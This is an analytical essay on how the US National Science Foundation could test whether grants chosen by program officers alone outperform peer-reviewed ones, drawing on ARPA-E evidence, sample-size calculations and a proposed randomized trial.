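| INSPIRE and RAISE | At least two program officers | Inquiry or outline, then a proposal | No published average | Up to $1 million for internally reviewed awards | Blind expert ratings of 50 INSPIRE and comparison projects |
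| Ideas Lab | Program officers, advised by a workshop panel | People, then ideas, then proposals | Over 13 months for the quantum lab | Up to $15 million for the quantum lab | Randomized trial of whether attendees collaborate |
| Convergence Accelerator | NSF, after outside review and a pitch | Proposal, then prototype and partners | About a year before the larger award | Up to $5.75 million | NSF's counts of startups, partners and follow-on money |

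The Ideas Lab trial has the strongest design, but the INSPIRE study is more useful for understanding risk. Neither tracked whether the projects succeeded. EAGER, which relies most on one person's judgment, has the least evidence.

### Why results are hard to measure

Program officers don't award EAGERs at random. Suppose 8% of EAGERs led to a breakthrough, compared with 5% of ordinary grants. Program officers might have chosen better than panels would have, or researchers with bolder ideas might have been more likely to apply, as with INSPIRE. The two percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

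Refused ideas would be useful to compare with funded ones, but many leave no record. NSF could cheaply fix part of this problem by requiring every concept outline to go through its ProSPCT website, which would leave a dated record of each idea and the reply.

In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) wants federal funders to publish the scores of unfunded applications so that outsiders can check whether an agency favors narrow theories. Some applicants would object to rivals reading their unproven ideas, but giving researchers confidential access would address most of that concern.

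The National Institutes of Health (NIH) may be moving the other way. It has told its institutes to stop relying on fixed score cutoffs, which gives staff more discretion. In August 2026 it also asked for comments on changing how it reports review results. According to Marcum, the plan would replace exact scores with broad categories, including one for the 26th to the 50th percentile. Anyone studying how far staff depart from reviewers' rankings needs to know where in that range a proposal fell.

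Breakthroughs are also rare and slow to emerge. A two-year project may look like a failure when it ends but prove important fifteen years later, by which time NSF will have changed or abolished the funding mechanism.

Citations arrive sooner, but papers in popular fields get more of them. A paper on language models might get 200 citations while one on insect vibrations gets 20, even if the second changed how everyone in its small field works. Evaluators can adjust for this by ranking each paper against others from the same year and subject, but that works less well for a project that starts a new field, because few similar papers exist.

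### How many awards a comparison needs

Suppose that 10% of projects chosen by internal review lead to a breakthrough, compared with 5% of those chosen by external review. Evaluators usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They also usually set a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists.

With *n* awards in each group, the gap between the two observed rates will vary by chance. Its standard deviation is

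√(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / √n = 0.3708 / √n.

If there were no real difference and both groups had the average rate of 7.5%, it would be

√(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) / √n = 0.3725 / √n.

To be significant, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 times the second figure. For an 80% chance of that, the true gap of 0.05 has to exceed this threshold by 0.842 times the first figure. So

0.05 = (1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3708) / √n,

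which gives √n = 20.85 and n = 435.

NSF made 283 EAGER awards in fiscal 2021, so making 435 would take about a year and a half at that rate. At the fiscal 2016 average of $175,000 each, they would cost $76 million, and the comparison group might cost the same amount. NSF made almost 5,000 SGER awards, easily enough for such a study.

The smaller instruments make too few awards to be evaluated on this measure. INSPIRE made 40 awards in its first year. At these rates, we would expect four breakthroughs among them and two in a comparison group of 40, and a study would have about a 13% chance of detecting the difference. Detection would be even harder for an Ideas Lab, which usually makes fewer than ten awards.

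Even 435 awards per group may be too few. If judges could recognize only half of the breakthroughs by the time of the study, the observed rates would be 5% and 2.5%, and each group would need about 905 awards. If the true rates were 2% and 1%, each group would need about 2,320, which is eight years of EAGERs at the 2021 pace.

Very few proposals produce a breakthrough, which is a good reason to measure other things as well. Evaluators can rate every proposal's risk before work starts. But a riskier set of projects is only better if enough of them eventually succeed, and evaluators can't tell that from the ratings.

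### What program directors did at ARPA-E

The best evidence on staff discretion in the available literature comes from ARPA-E, a federal agency that funds risky energy technology. Outside experts score every full proposal, but a program director recommends which ones to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, could therefore compare the directors' choices with the proposals that would have been selected by score alone.

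One study examined 1,216 proposals submitted to ARPA-E between 2009 and 2015, with an average of three reviews each. It assumed that an agency following the scores would have funded the same number of projects in each program, but chosen the proposals with the highest average scores. It called a funded project "promoted" if it ranked below those proposals. ARPA-E's electric-car battery program, for example, funded nine of 74 proposals, and they came from across the whole range of scores rather than from the top nine.

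Of 165 completed projects, worth $393 million in total, directors promoted 55%. The figure would have been closer to 69% if they had ignored reviewers' scores, so they evidently paid some attention to reviewers but overruled them about half the time.

They also tended to back proposals that had at least one champion. When Goldstein and Kearney took both the highest and the lowest score into account, each extra point on the highest score raised the chance of funding by about 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made almost no difference. On these estimates, a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 was about eight percentage points more likely to win funding than one with three 4s, despite its lower average.

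Directors also seemed to favor proposals that reviewers called "creative", even among proposals with the same average score. I would put less weight on this finding because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and was one of 15 tested.

By early 2016, the promoted projects had done about as well as the others. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have produced a publication, 2.6 points more likely to have produced a patent application, and 3.1 points more likely to have attracted investment or made other commercial progress. The margins of error are wide, roughly 15 points either way for publications and 23 for patent applications, so the promoted projects could have been considerably better or worse without the study detecting it.

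Even if the two groups did equally well, this could be because the directors were good at spotting promising projects that reviewers had underrated, or because the scores were such poor predictors that projects picked by lottery from the lower-ranked proposals would have done just as well. Goldstein and Kearney had no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over, so they couldn't tell whether those would have done better.

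Research on NIH grants doesn't settle how well peer-review scores predict results. One study covering nearly 30 years found that grants with better scores had more publications and citations. A reanalysis of the same data found that scores were informative only for the very best-rated grants, and a study of one NIH institute found no relationship between scores and results after accounting for the size of the grant.

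The ARPA-E findings apply best to NSF's ordinary programs, where a program officer can also read the reviews and overrule them, and less well to EAGER and RAISE. An ARPA-E director who backs a divisive proposal knows that at least one outside expert rated it highly, while an EAGER program officer may have no outside opinion.

ARPA-E's directors also have more reason to take risks, because they serve three-year terms, can't expect a career at the agency, and design the programs they run. NSF's rotators are in a somewhat similar position, but its permanent staff are not. The results concern energy technology, where a patent or an investor within five years is a reasonable sign of progress, though either would mean very little for a project in pure mathematics.

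### NSF's own reviews since 2024

The National Science Board's merit review commission had a good opportunity to study whether staff or outside experts choose better projects, but this was not one of its three main questions. The commission spent three years studying merit review and examined a decade of proposal data, according to *Merit Review* (2025). It also surveyed NSF staff, held focus groups and asked the public for comments. FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026) lists the three questions as whether merit review is transparent enough, whether it helps NSF build a broad portfolio, and whether it draws on the full range of expertise.

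In its summary of the December 2025 report, the National Science Board (2025) concludes that competition based on expert review is the best way to award funds. It also wants program officers "empowered in decision-making and portfolio construction to the maximum extent possible". These positions are compatible if officers use expert reviews to make their decisions, as at ARPA-E, but they offer less support for making awards without expert review.

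The figures in the summary mostly concern the two review criteria. In the staff survey, 96% of respondents said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% said the same of broader impacts. Intellectual merit was given more weight by 61%, although the rules do not rank the two. These answers are useful for rewriting the criteria, but they do not show which projects succeed. The summary does not compare the results of internally and externally reviewed awards.

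NSF then missed another opportunity in December 2025, when it cut the minimum number of reviews in all of its programs at once. If it had started with half of them, it could have compared them with the other half. Comparing awards from before and after the change won't work well, because too much else changed at the same time. For example, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that by February 2026 NSF had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier.

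More recent plans are better suited to producing evidence. In September 2026, Stone announced that NSF would try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that a panel seeking consensus might reject. NSF would also develop new measures of novelty and try distributed review, in which applicants typically review each other's proposals. Golden tickets would formalize something close to what ARPA-E's directors did when they backed proposals with one champion.

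NSF has also set up an Office of Metascience (metascience is the study of how science works). Researchers have doubts about the plan, according to the title of Zhang (2026), *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Evidence Plan* describes a pilot method for measuring the results of its awards, which may use text-analysis software so that grant holders have less to report.

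Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that most proposed NSF reforms are impossible to judge at present, because funders run too few experiments and have no widely accepted measure of scientific quality. Running more experiments would be much easier than agreeing on such a measure. Golden tickets will add to the evidence only if NSF also continues to review a comparable set of proposals under the old rules.

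### A trial NSF could run

Suppose NSF invited 1,000 eight-page proposals for exploratory research and had enough money for 200 awards. Twenty program officers would each judge 50 proposals alone, as for an EAGER, and another 50 with three outside reviews of each, as for an ordinary grant. Within each field, NSF would randomly assign every proposal to two officers, one judging it alone and the other using reviews. Neither would know the other's decision.

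Each officer would choose ten proposals from each set, which gives 200 choices for each method. If the two methods' choices matched about as often as ARPA-E's directors agreed with the scores, both methods would select 90 of the same proposals, and each would select 110 that the other did not.

NSF would fund the 90 proposals that both internal and external review had chosen. It would then assign the remaining 110 awards by lottery, 55 to proposals that only internal review had chosen and 55 to proposals that only external review had chosen. Only these disputed proposals are worth studying, because the choice of review method makes no difference to the rest.

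The first results could arrive within months. Outside experts would rate all 220 disputed proposals for risk and originality without knowing which method had chosen them. They would read summaries that one team had written in a uniform style, so that applicants' tone did not influence the ratings. With 110 proposals in each group, the trial would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

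Over the following years, NSF could compare what the two sets of funded projects produced, including failures. It could also find out what happened to the 110 proposals that lost the lottery. If many of the researchers who proposed them did the work anyway with other money, the awards made less difference than they seemed to.

One round would include far too few funded projects to compare breakthrough rates. With 55 on each side per round, NSF would need eight rounds to reach 435 per side. At $175,000 per award, each round would cost $35 million, or about 0.4% of NSF's annual budget, and most of that would pay for research NSF might well want to fund anyway. The 3,000 outside reviews would add about 1.5% to the number NSF collected in fiscal 2025. Program officers' time is scarcer, since each would have to read 100 proposals.

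IFP's *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants* proposes that NSF pilot random awards among good but unfunded proposals. NSF already turns down many proposals that are rated as highly as the ones it funds, and a lottery would make the role of luck explicit. Some applicants would dislike losing a grant this way, though the paper notes that lottery participants in New Zealand, Germany and Switzerland mostly gave positive feedback.

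Political interference could also affect the comparison. If senior officials blocked some awards, NSF would have to analyze those proposals in their original groups to keep the comparison random. This risk may be lower than it looked in the summer. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF has backed away from a plan to follow a White House budget office proposal to give political appointees approval power over grants.

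The trial wouldn't measure two effects that may matter a great deal. Officers would judge finished proposals, so it wouldn't test the early conversations in which they help researchers shape an idea. Because everyone would answer the same call, it also couldn't show whether internal review attracts bold ideas that researchers would otherwise not submit.

A staggered rollout could test both. NSF already plans to expand short grants modeled on EAGER, with applications of a few pages and quick decisions. It could choose at random which programs offer them in the first year and which in the second, log every inquiry, and ask outside experts to rate the ideas each group received.
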